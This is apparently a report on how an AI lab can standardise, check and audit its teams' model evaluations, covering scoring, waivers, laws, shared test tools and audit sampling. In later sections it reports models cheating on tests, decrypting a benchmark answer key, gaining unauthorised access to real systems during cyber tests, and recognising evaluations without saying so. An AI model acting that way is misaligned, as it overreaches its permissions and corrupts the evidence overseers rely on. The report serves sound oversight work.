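Suppose a team fine-tunes a model for customer service. The central group gives it 4 for its model list, because the evaluator counts the versions missing from the list each month and has fixed the step where they got lost. The team gets 3 for testing on time and 3 for elicitation, because it follows the rules for both but has never measured whether they are good enough. It gets 4 for evidence, because the central group regularly tries to repeat results from the team's records and the team fixes any problem that prevents this. It gets 2 for handling bad results, because it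 has a written rule for referring them but ignored it twice. The average is 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2, which does not count as effective.

The team could raise that average to 3.4 by perfecting its record-keeping while still ignoring bad results. A lab should therefore set a minimum for each area as well as for the average. Real agencies' scores can be just as uneven. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration reached level 5 for incident response in 2025 but only level 2 in six other areas.

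Level 4 is demanding but attainable. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports that inspectors rated 18 of 23 large agencies not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that the department fell short in 2025 for the sixth year running. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, EPA OIG (2026), rated that agency level 4 overall, with 19 of 25 measures at that level.

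FEDweek reports that both agencies and inspectors complained that some of the scale's measures were not useful. Like BSIMM's scores, the ratings measure practices more than results.

### Waivers

A team will eventually miss part of the minimum for a good reason, such as an evaluation harness that breaks on a new kind of model. If teams must either cancel the launch or keep quiet about the gap, some will keep quiet. A waiver, which is a recorded and time-limited permission to miss part of the minimum, lets them report the gap and still launch.

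The executive who would answer for the launch should be the one to grant any waiver of the minimum, after hearing from the central group. The team's manager has too much interest in approving one. The central group shouldn't grant waivers alone either, because some of them will result from its own delays.

For security requirements, federal agencies use something similar to a waiver, called a plan of action and milestones, when, for example, a software supplier can't yet provide a required attestation but intends to. Inspectors also consider compensating controls, which are protections that make up for a missing one. A lab's waiver could likewise state which test is missing, why, when the team will run it and what protection applies in the meantime, such as limiting the model to 100 internal users.

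Thirty days is a sensible limit for a waiver. It should end sooner if the model changes or gets a wider audience, and it should be renewed at most once. A waiver should cover only a missing test, never a bad result. For the highest tier, the lab could refuse all waivers for weapons tests.

The number of waivers is also informative. Suppose ten teams each make four lower-risk releases in a quarter, and each release must meet ten requirements. If the lab grants 20 waivers across those 400 requirements, the waiver rate is 5%, with an average of two waivers per team.

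If 14 of the 20 waivers concern the same requirement, teams are missing it in 35% of releases. The requirement is then probably wrong, or the lab hasn't given the teams what they need to meet it. If one team has six waivers, the team may be the problem, and the lab should talk to it before concluding that it is careless. At a 5% rate, a given team would get six or more by chance only about 1.4% of the time, but with ten teams the chance that at least one does is about 13%.

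A count of zero can be worse than either. If the register is empty but an audit of 20 evaluations finds five with missing parts, the teams are ignoring the minimum. These cut-offs are judgements, and a lab would have to adjust them after collecting a few quarters of its own data.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois all require a published framework, but none prescribes particular tests. The EU requires evaluation, also without a fixed list of tests.

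| Law | Does it prescribe tests? | What it fixes | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | A published framework, which the company must follow | No routine check |
| New York RAISE Act | No | A published framework that describes the company's approach "in detail" | A new state office with power to make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | A published framework, from 2028 | A yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
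| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, but lists no particular tests | Duties for providers of the most capable models | EU regulators, plus outside evaluators with "appropriate" access under the Code |

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has them. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), adds that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*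 (2025) calls the law a "very light-touch approach". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

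That penalty also gives labs a reason to keep a precise minimum internal. Publishing it makes every missed test a possible violation, while a promise of "appropriate" testing is hard to prove broken. If the published framework provides for waivers, a lab can be more specific with less risk, because an approved exception then complies with the framework.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company can have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation and its rationale, and assess the company's internal controls. The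 company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

A good waiver register would give this auditor most of the explanations the law requires. But the audit, like Anthropic's yearly outside review, mainly tests whether the company followed the rules, which resembles a check for level 3 on the federal scale.

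The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Providers can show compliance by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. They propose three levels of access, ranging from sending prompts with minimal information about the model to inspecting its internals with comprehensive information. A lab could specify one of these levels for each tier of its own minimum standard.

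The state laws also leave gaps below the company level. Computing power used for fine-tuning is added to that used for the original training when applying the 10²⁶ threshold, so a small update to a very large model is covered, but a small model trained from scratch is not. Each company also describes for itself how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", so the lab has to define the term in its own trigger for every team.

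### Do teams stop at the minimum?

A written minimum can lower standards as well as raise them. A team that would have tested for two weeks may stop after the required three days. Federal guidance reflects a similar concern, encouraging inspectors to look at the practical effect of weak controls as well as whether the controls exist.

How much this matters depends on how high the minimum is. In the ten-model lab described at the start, five teams had a sensitivity of 0.8 and five had 0.3, for an average of 0.55. If every team must reach 0.6, the average rises even if all five better teams drop to the minimum. If the minimum brings the weaker teams only to 0.5, the average rises if the better teams stay at 0.8, but falls if four or more of them drop to 0.5. A low minimum is therefore much riskier in a lab where most teams test well than in one where many barely test.

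Tiers help because riskier models have a higher minimum, so a team that does only the minimum on a risky model has still tested it substantially. But tiers depend on ranking models correctly by risk, and for alignment that ranking is unreliable. The minimum should therefore include time for open-ended testing, say one day in a five-day evaluation, in which the evaluator looks for problems that no required test covers and logs what they tried. The model may also find this testing harder to recognise as a test, because it is less familiar. When the evaluator finds a real problem, the central group can add a test for it to the next version of the minimum.

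A bored evaluator could still do little testing during the day and write a plausible log. The central group can check the hours and read the log, but to judge the effort it would have to spend a day testing some of the same models itself.

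## Shared tools, and checking that teams get comparable results

Two teams can meet the same minimum requirements and still report different scores for the same model, because written rules never settle every choice a tester makes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of which choices matter. A lab can standardise many of these choices by giving every team the same software, and measure the remaining disagreement by having several teams test the same model.

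### The choices that change a score

Some of the most systematic evidence comes from governments. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by public institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. The main aim of the tests was to learn about testing methods. In the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, the 79-task Intercode and the much harder 40-task Cybench. They started from common settings and then changed one setting at a time.

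When the testers added reasoning instructions or a worked example to the prompt, average success on Intercode fell from 67.5% to about 62% for one model and from 56.5% to as low as 50.8% for the other. But the prompt had no significant effect in a statistical model of all the runs, so the drops may be partly or wholly due to chance.

A prompt can matter much more when the test measures behaviour instead of skill. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempts a model to cheat, telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The study took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, two teams whose prompts differed by that one line could have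 reached opposite conclusions about Fable 5.2.

Removing a tool also made little difference in the joint exercise, because the models worked around its absence. Without the tool for running Python programs, they ran Python from the command line, but on Intercode this took one model 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. A team that combined a missing tool with a tight token budget might therefore have seen many more failures than occurred in the exercise.

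The number of attempts matters because an agent's results vary between attempts. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 39 tasks, and the other model did on 45. A team that reports average success will get a much lower figure than a team that counts a task as solved after one success. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

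A team that makes only one attempt may miss a rare success. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and five attempts would all fail 17% of the time.

The same result shows how much the model version matters. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had described only weeks earlier in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A team that recorded only "Mythos Preview" would have left out the checkpoint, which explains the difference.

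A tenfold increase in the token budget helped a lot in UK AISI's own tests, but doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference in the joint exercise, probably because the models differed. One model in the joint exercise ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but in 55% of its runs it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model needed more of them, and the tester has to raise the limit to see whether the score changes. OpenAI recommends describing the score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the highest budget the team can afford.

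OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a session as it gets longer. A harness without it would have made the model look weaker than it was.

The grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, can introduce errors as large as any of these. In another part of the joint exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models and a group of people judged from the same records whether agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the people failed it but some AI judges passed it. The two agents' average pass rates differed by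 about 23 points when people graded them, and a bad grader could easily hide a difference of that size. The people also sometimes disagreed with each other, particularly about whether a borderline task was harmful.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the only setting with a clear effect in the cybersecurity runs. Raising it made one model perform worse and didn't affect the other. The choice of task set mattered more than any setting. This suggests that, at least for capability tests, a lab should make sure its teams use the same tasks before it standardises the wording of prompts. This advice is less certain for today's best models. The two models tested solved about a tenth of Cybench or less, so no setting could have made their results much worse.

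### What Inspect, Petri and Bloom do

Inspect is an open-source harness that UK AISI created for its own tests and for others to use. An Inspect task has a set of problems, a "solver" that prompts the model and gives it tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Inspect runs the solver on each problem as many times as the tester chooses, stops at any token or time limit, and passes the outcome to the scorer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists long dialogues, agent frameworks and grading by a model among the things Inspect can handle.

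Each run produces a log with the settings, prompts and replies, tool calls, token counts and scores. A central group can read the log without asking the team what it did, and can rescore the saved answers with a different scorer without rerunning the tested model. When members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran an earlier joint exercise in Inspect, they found that a common tool for analysing results helped them exchange expertise efficiently. However, changing tools creates extra work. When METR moved from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, it had to evaluate models again so that their scores would be comparable.

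A team using Inspect can still change almost everything, including the prompt, the tools, the limits, the number of attempts and the grader. The log of a run with half the required token budget looks as complete as one from a run with the full budget. So the central group should supply a locked settings file with the harness, and have a script compare every log against it.

Petri and Bloom, which Anthropic released as open source in late 2025, automate alignment tests. In Petri, a tester writes a short instruction describing a situation. An AI model called the auditor then simulates that situation for the model being tested by writing its background instructions, speaking as the user and making up the results of any tools. The auditor can continue for many turns, or go back and try a different approach. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.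 The tester receives the transcripts, the scores and the judge's explanations.

Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and works in four stages. It works out what the behaviour would look like, writes scenarios that might bring it out, runs them on the model under test, and scores each transcript. The main result is the share of runs in which the behaviour clearly appeared. Bloom normally writes new scenarios every time, so two teams that test for "deception" may use quite different scenarios unless they share the whole configuration.

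In both tools, teams can choose which model plays the auditor or writes the scenarios, and which one judges. When Anthropic compared Bloom's judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lab that upgrades its judge halfway through a quarter should therefore rescore some old transcripts with the new judge.

| Choice | What a shared tool can settle | What it leaves open |
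|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everyone uses one stored version | Whether that version suits each model |
| Tools | Everyone gets the same list | Tools that exist in only one team's product |
| Attempts | The number, and how to combine them | How many it takes to see a rare success |
| Token budget | One limit for all | Whether the score would keep rising |
| Harness | The same loop and the same handling of long sessions | Whether another harness would get more out of the model |
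| Grader | The same judge and instructions | Whether the judge is right |
| Model version | An exact name in the log | Whether the same version goes on sale |

Most of the right-hand column concerns sensitivity, which a shared tool does not guarantee. OpenAI recommends a fixed setup for comparing models and the strongest credible setup for finding out what a model can do. A lab needs both, so each team can do one run with locked settings for comparison and another in which it tries to get the best performance it can, for deciding whether the model is dangerous. In the second run, a team will overestimate the model if it adjusts its prompts on the same tasks it later scores. UK AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

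### Giving five teams the same model

Even with shared tools, a lab will not know how closely its teams' results agree until they test the same model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the US, UK and Singapore government institutes all tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks in late 2024. They recorded their settings and prompts so that network members could discuss how these choices had affected the results. A lab can do the same with a frozen version of one of its own models.

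Suppose that five teams each draw 200 tasks at random from one large pool and run the reference model once on each task.

| Team | Score | Distance from the average | Distance squared | Reports crossing 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | −6 | 36 | No |
| B | 48% | 0 | 0 | No |
| C | 51% | +3 | 9 | Yes |
| D | 39% | −9 | 81 | No |
| E | 60% | +12 | 144 | Yes |

The average is 48%. The squared distances add up to 270, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of teams) gives a variance of 67.5 squared points.

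Some of that variation is luck, because the teams drew different tasks. For a model that succeeds 48% of the time on 200 tasks, luck should contribute a variance of 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200 = 0.00125, or about 12.5 squared percentage points. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 67.5 leaves 55, so the teams' different methods add a standard deviation of √55, or about 7.4 percentage points, to their scores.

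Chance alone would produce this much spread only about once in 4,000 tries, so the teams almost certainly differ. The size of the difference is far less certain because there are only five teams, and the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23 points.

Two teams report that the model has crossed a 50% threshold and three report that it hasn't, so only 4 of the 10 pairs of teams agree. Luck typically produces a difference of about 5 points, which easily explains the three-point disagreement between teams B and C but not the 21-point disagreement between teams D and E.

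Giving everyone more tasks would barely help. With 800 tasks each, the variance from luck would fall to about 3 squared points, but the standard deviation of the scores would fall only from 8.2 to 7.6 points.

The easiest next step is to regrade all five teams' saved logs with one grader. Suppose the scores become 45%, 48%, 50%, 43% and 54%. The variance is now 18.5, and subtracting the 12.5 for luck leaves 6, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Different graders would then account for most of the original disagreement, and the rest could easily be luck. The lab would check one grader against human experts and then have every team use it.

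If re-marking the logs changes little, all five teams should run the same 200 tasks. Teams D and E can then swap settings one at a time until the gap between their results closes. They should also swap the tools and the token budget together, since a missing tool may hurt results only when the budget is tight.

If this were a new model, the lab would also have to decide whether to treat it as dangerous during the investigation. Averaging the scores would give 48%, which could falsely reassure the lab. If team E's extra successes are genuine, the model can do the tasks, and the other teams failed to elicit the ability. If the model cheated or had seen the answers, team E's score is too high. Somebody should read team E's successful runs first, and until then the lab should assume the model has crossed the threshold.

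The check also helps to judge later results from only one team. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, a model that one team scores at 45% has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring above 50% with another team. Until the teams' scores agree more closely, the central group could retest any model that scores within about eight points of a threshold.

It makes sense to run the exercise twice, first with locked settings and then with each team free to do its best. If the teams' scores differ in the locked runs, something is not really locked. If the locked scores agree and the free ones don't, some teams are better than others at bringing out what a model can do, and the weaker teams probably need training more than new software.

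Teams can agree and still be wrong, so a lab can add a second reference model for alignment tests and deliberately give it a flaw. If all five teams miss the flaw, their tests are too weak. Anthropic did something similar with Bloom, which distinguished models with a planted quirk from an ordinary one in nine out of ten cases.

### When everyone shares a mistake

Companies with a wider variety of software had more breaches, but unlike varied software, varied tests have the advantage that one can catch what another misses.

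Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. A similar mistake in a lab's only evaluation harness would affect every team that used it.

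The investigation also shows an advantage of keeping records in one place, since a lab whose teams kept logs in different formats would struggle to search them all. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident came to light only after the company began gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

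A problem in shared infrastructure can also stop testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test went outside their task and took action against real people. It reported the incident in August, and on October 1 its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume, after the institute had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. A lab that lost its only cyber environment for several weeks would have to delay its launches or release models without the test. Maintaining a second environment costs money but is probably worthwhile for the riskiest tests.

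### When the model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise tests, and a well-known test is presumably easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model searching the web for answers to a public benchmark realised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases reflected its skill at finding the answer key.

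In alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure but describes the finding more broadly, as the model considering whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider a possibility without concluding that it is true. The 96% would also be less worrying if the model were nearly as suspicious in ordinary work, because it would then have little reason to behave differently in a test. To interpret the figure, a lab needs to know how often the model is suspicious in real use, much as Apollo compared its GPT-5.5 runs with runs that lacked the incentive to fail.

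A model's written remarks are an unreliable guide to whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A team that counted only written remarks would have thought the newer model was less aware of tests.

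The evidence on how awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark made it cheat less, so an ordinary alignment test might make it look better aligned than it is. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

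A lab therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every alignment score by a fixed amount. Labs also don't always publish the information readers need to make a better correction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

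Teams can measure some of this themselves by running each scenario with and without a line that identifies it as a test. Fifty runs of each version would usually reveal a change as big as Fable 5.2's. Detecting a change as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400 runs of each, which is hardly worth the money. A large change means the team should not rely on the score. Finding no change is only mildly reassuring, because the line would make little difference to a model that had already recognised the test.

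Varying the tests should help if models are recognising details that every test from one harness shares, such as a recurring invented company or the wording of the instructions. It would help less if they recognise the general type of situation, in which an AI happens to find a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The 96% figure came from an outside institute's tests, which suggests that Mythos 5.2 was not just recognising Anthropic's own harness.

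Realism is probably more useful than variety for its own sake. In the joint exercise, some agents detected that they were in a simulation, and the testers blamed much of this on the design of the tools. For example, one imitation of GitHub's search function didn't accept the search terms that the real site does. Coding sessions that testers built on top of Petri were more convincing, and Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could not reliably tell them from real ones. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at telling the difference. Still, a model team has an advantage in making tests realistic, because it knows what real use of its product looks like and can copy it.

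### A common core and independent additions

A reasonable compromise is for every team to run a common core of tests in the same way, then use the day of open-ended testing required by the minimum bar for additional tests it designs itself.

Suppose a team spends all five days of an evaluation on the core, with a sensitivity of 0.80. If it moves one day to its own tests, the core's sensitivity might fall to 0.76. If the team's own tests find 40% of the dangers that the core misses, the total sensitivity is 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.40 ≈ 0.86. The change raises total sensitivity as long as the team's own tests find more than about one in six of the dangers that the core misses. These figures are invented, but a competent evaluator should be able to find one in six without much difficulty. A weak evaluator might not, and should spend the fifth day on the core.

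In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the core can take up most of the time, because the main risk is that a team doesn't try hard enough, and shared tools and settings help reduce that risk. In alignment evaluations, a lab should reserve more time for additions and replace part of the core regularly. Replacing tests makes it harder to compare models over time, so whenever the core changes, the lab should run both the old and new versions on its reference model.

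The lab also needs a rule for when a team's own tests conflict with the core tests. A team's results can raise concerns about a model that passed the core tests, but they should never clear a model that failed them. Otherwise, a team with a launch date to meet could keep designing tests until its model passed one. Because each team's own tests are different, nobody should use them to rank the teams or their models.

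The additions also have to be independent. If ten teams all use the same AI model to write and judge their scenarios, their tests will have different stories but many of the same blind spots. The central group can reduce this risk by having some teams use auditor and judge models from another developer, or write a few scenarios by hand based on failures in real use.

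## Choosing and sizing an audit sample

A reference model shows how well teams test when they know the central group will compare their results. It is a poorer guide to how they test an ordinary release, when the evaluator is busy and the launch is two days away. For most ordinary releases, the central group has only the team's own report. It can't redo every evaluation, so it has to choose some to check and work out how far the results apply to the rest.

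### Why self-reports need checking

People at one company can rate the same work quite differently, even if they have nothing to hide. *Evaluating software security maturity using OWASP SAMM* (Fucci, Alégroth and colleagues, 2024) studied a company that makes a platform for financial services. Seventeen employees each answered SAMM's 90 questions about the company's security practices. A focus group of seven, including three of those employees, then discussed the practices for about three hours, and a researcher answered the same questions based on what they said.

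The ratings depended on people's roles. On SAMM's scale of 0 to 3, verification staff, who test the software, gave a 2 for testing it against its security requirements, while managers rated this 1 at most. Developers, verification staff and managers rated their own areas relatively highly, but architects and operations staff rated theirs more critically. Some of the disagreement probably arose because developers seemed not to know how much security testing the verification staff did.

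However, the survey and the focus group mostly agreed. The larger gaps, of about one point, were in a few design and operations practices, and the focus group usually gave the lower rating. The survey took each person 49 minutes on average, so it is a quick way to find practices that deserve a closer look. But both methods relied on what employees said, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either was right. Confidence is not a good substitute for checking either, because confident answers tended to be higher, which could mean that those people knew more or that they were optimistic. The study covers only one company, and many respondents skipped the questions about confidence.

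The US Defense Department had relied on contractors' own statements that they met its security requirements and had verified only some of those statements, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). In 2019, the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The department responded with a programme to verify compliance, which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes. Independent assessments were due to begin on November 10, 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the government suspended them in July. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) adds that the department wanted to consider the burden on small businesses.

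Contractors doubt their own scores too. MeriTalk (2026) reports that in a survey of 302 contractors, the average self-assessed score rose in a year from 33 to 51 out of a possible 110, while the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. CyberSheath, a vendor, produced the survey, so the results should be treated with some caution. The fall in confidence might even be a good sign, if the prospect of an outside assessment made companies check their own answers more carefully.

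Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI companies need independent checks because other industries have had bad experiences with firms "checking their own homework". They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where auditors can rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Audits within a lab vary in the same way, from reading a team's summary to retesting the model.

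### What counts as a defect

The auditor has to decide what counts as a failure before drawing the sample. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which guides audits of US federal agencies, defines a failure as a required step that was not carried out. One of its examples is an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled.

For a lab, an audit defect can be either a missed requirement that no waiver covers or an error that makes the evaluation's result or decision wrong. Defects include running a question set once instead of the required three times and testing a different checkpoint from the one released, but not spelling mistakes in the report.

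Missed requirements and wrong results are worth counting separately. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current standard on sampling for auditors of US public companies, notes that a skipped control does not always cause an error in the accounts, because a payment with no approval on file may still be proper. Similarly, if 10% of a lab's evaluations have a missing step, far fewer than 10% of its safety decisions may be wrong.

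The auditor can look for defects in three ways.

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | Compares the logs, settings and decision with the minimum bar | Skipped steps, the wrong version, a bad result that nobody referred | Weak prompts or graders that the rules allow |
| Repeating the evaluation | Tests the same version again, with more effort or another harness | Abilities that the team failed to bring out, grading errors | Dangers that the repeat also fails to bring out |
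| Searching for models that nobody evaluated | Starts from training and serving records and looks for a matching evaluation | Missing models and versions | Models that are missing from those records too |

Because a script already checks the settings in every log, the auditor can spend time on questions that need judgement, such as whether the evaluator read the failed answers or whether the reason for a waiver was genuine. Federal security reviews also save effort by rotating some of their questions. CISA lists core measures that inspectors rate every year and others that they rate on a two-year cycle. A lab could likewise check the most important requirements in every audit and rotate the rest.

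Repeating an evaluation with the team's own settings will mostly reproduce the team's mistakes. For alignment, even a different test could easily miss what the first one missed if the model notices that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an evaluation of Claude 4.6 in which Apollo Research found that the model often remarked on being tested, and concluded that the results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

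An auditor who samples completed evaluations can confirm that the evaluated models exist but cannot find a model that nobody evaluated, however large the sample. Financial auditors have the same problem with sales that a company failed to record, and the PCAOB suggests looking for them by starting from shipping documents instead of the recorded sales. Similarly, an auditor in a lab could pick 30 models from the register of models answering requests and look for an evaluation of each.

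If both lists use the same model names, a computer can compare them in full, and the auditor needs to investigate only the mismatches. The register can also have gaps, for example when a model runs on a contractor's machines. Large organisations do lose track of the systems they run. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance* for fiscal year 2024 recommended that the US health department update its inventories to include systems active on its own network.

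### How many evaluations to check

Suppose a lab has many evaluations, a share p of which have a defect, and an auditor picks n evaluations at random. Each pick has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The lab wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the defect rate is as high as p. At a confidence level C of 95%, for example, it accepts a 5% chance of being fooled. So it sets

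(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

and takes logarithms of both sides, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. To rule out a defect rate of 5% with 95% confidence, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor has to check 59 evaluations and find no defects.

| Defect rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
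| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 11 | 17 |

Halving the defect rate to be ruled out roughly doubles the number of checks needed, as does moving from 90% to 99% confidence. Published figures closely match this table. For a 5% rate, PCAOB gives 60 clean items as an example of enough, and GAO/CIGIE asks for 45 at 90% confidence and 58 at 95%, although 58 checks give only 94.9%. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, have the same numbers as the table for defect rates of 5%, 10% and 25% at 90% and 99% confidence. They propose a different kind of audit, in which staff at an AI lab have to explain research work to an independent auditor, so that the lab can tell whether any human understands what its AI systems wrote.

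"95% confidence" means that if 5% of evaluations had defects, a sample of 59 would come out clean only about one time in 20. It does not mean that the defect rate is 95% likely to be below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the lab knew beforehand. A clean sample is also compatible with a rate of 2% or 3%, which would mean 20 or 30 defective evaluations a year in a lab that runs 1,000.

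The formula also assumes that a check always finds a defect if there is one. If a check finds only 70% of defects, a 5% defect rate appears as 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. The number of checks needed is then ln(0.05) / ln(0.965) = 84.1, so the sample rises from 59 to 85. If checks find only half of the defects, the lab needs 119. The detection rate can also vary widely by kind of defect within one audit, since reading records is likely to find nearly every missing run but very few cases of weak elicitation.

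Small numbers of evaluations work in the lab's favour, because each check uses up part of the total. If a lab has 60 evaluations and 6 have defects, 23 checks are enough, compared with 29 from the formula. To miss all six, the auditor would have to leave every one of them among the 37 unchecked evaluations, and the chance of that is

37/60 × 36/59 × 35/58 × 34/57 × 33/56 × 32/55 = 4.6%

which leaves a 95.4% chance of drawing at least one. With 22 checks, the chance would be 94.5%. If only 3 of the 60 have defects, the auditor needs 38 checks for the same confidence.

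Whether a lab has enough staff time for this depends on the kind of check. Reading 23 records at half a staff-day each would take about 12 staff-days, while repeating 23 full evaluations at 15 staff-days each would take 345. In the earlier 60-release example, the central group had only 200 staff-days left for helping the teams and auditing them. It could read 23 records and repeat the most important test for five of those releases, which fits GAO/CIGIE's advice to use one sample for several purposes where possible. The five repeats are worth doing because they might find a defect, but if all five are clean, they rule out only defect rates above about 45%.

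### When the sample comes from a few teams

An auditor can save time by visiting a few teams and checking several evaluations from each, since every team has its own tools and habits to learn. The 2025 audit of the US health department, for example, included systems from five of its divisions, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* (2026). But one team's evaluations tend to be good or bad together, because the same person runs them with the same prompts, so an auditor who has found four clean evaluations from a team learns little from a fifth.

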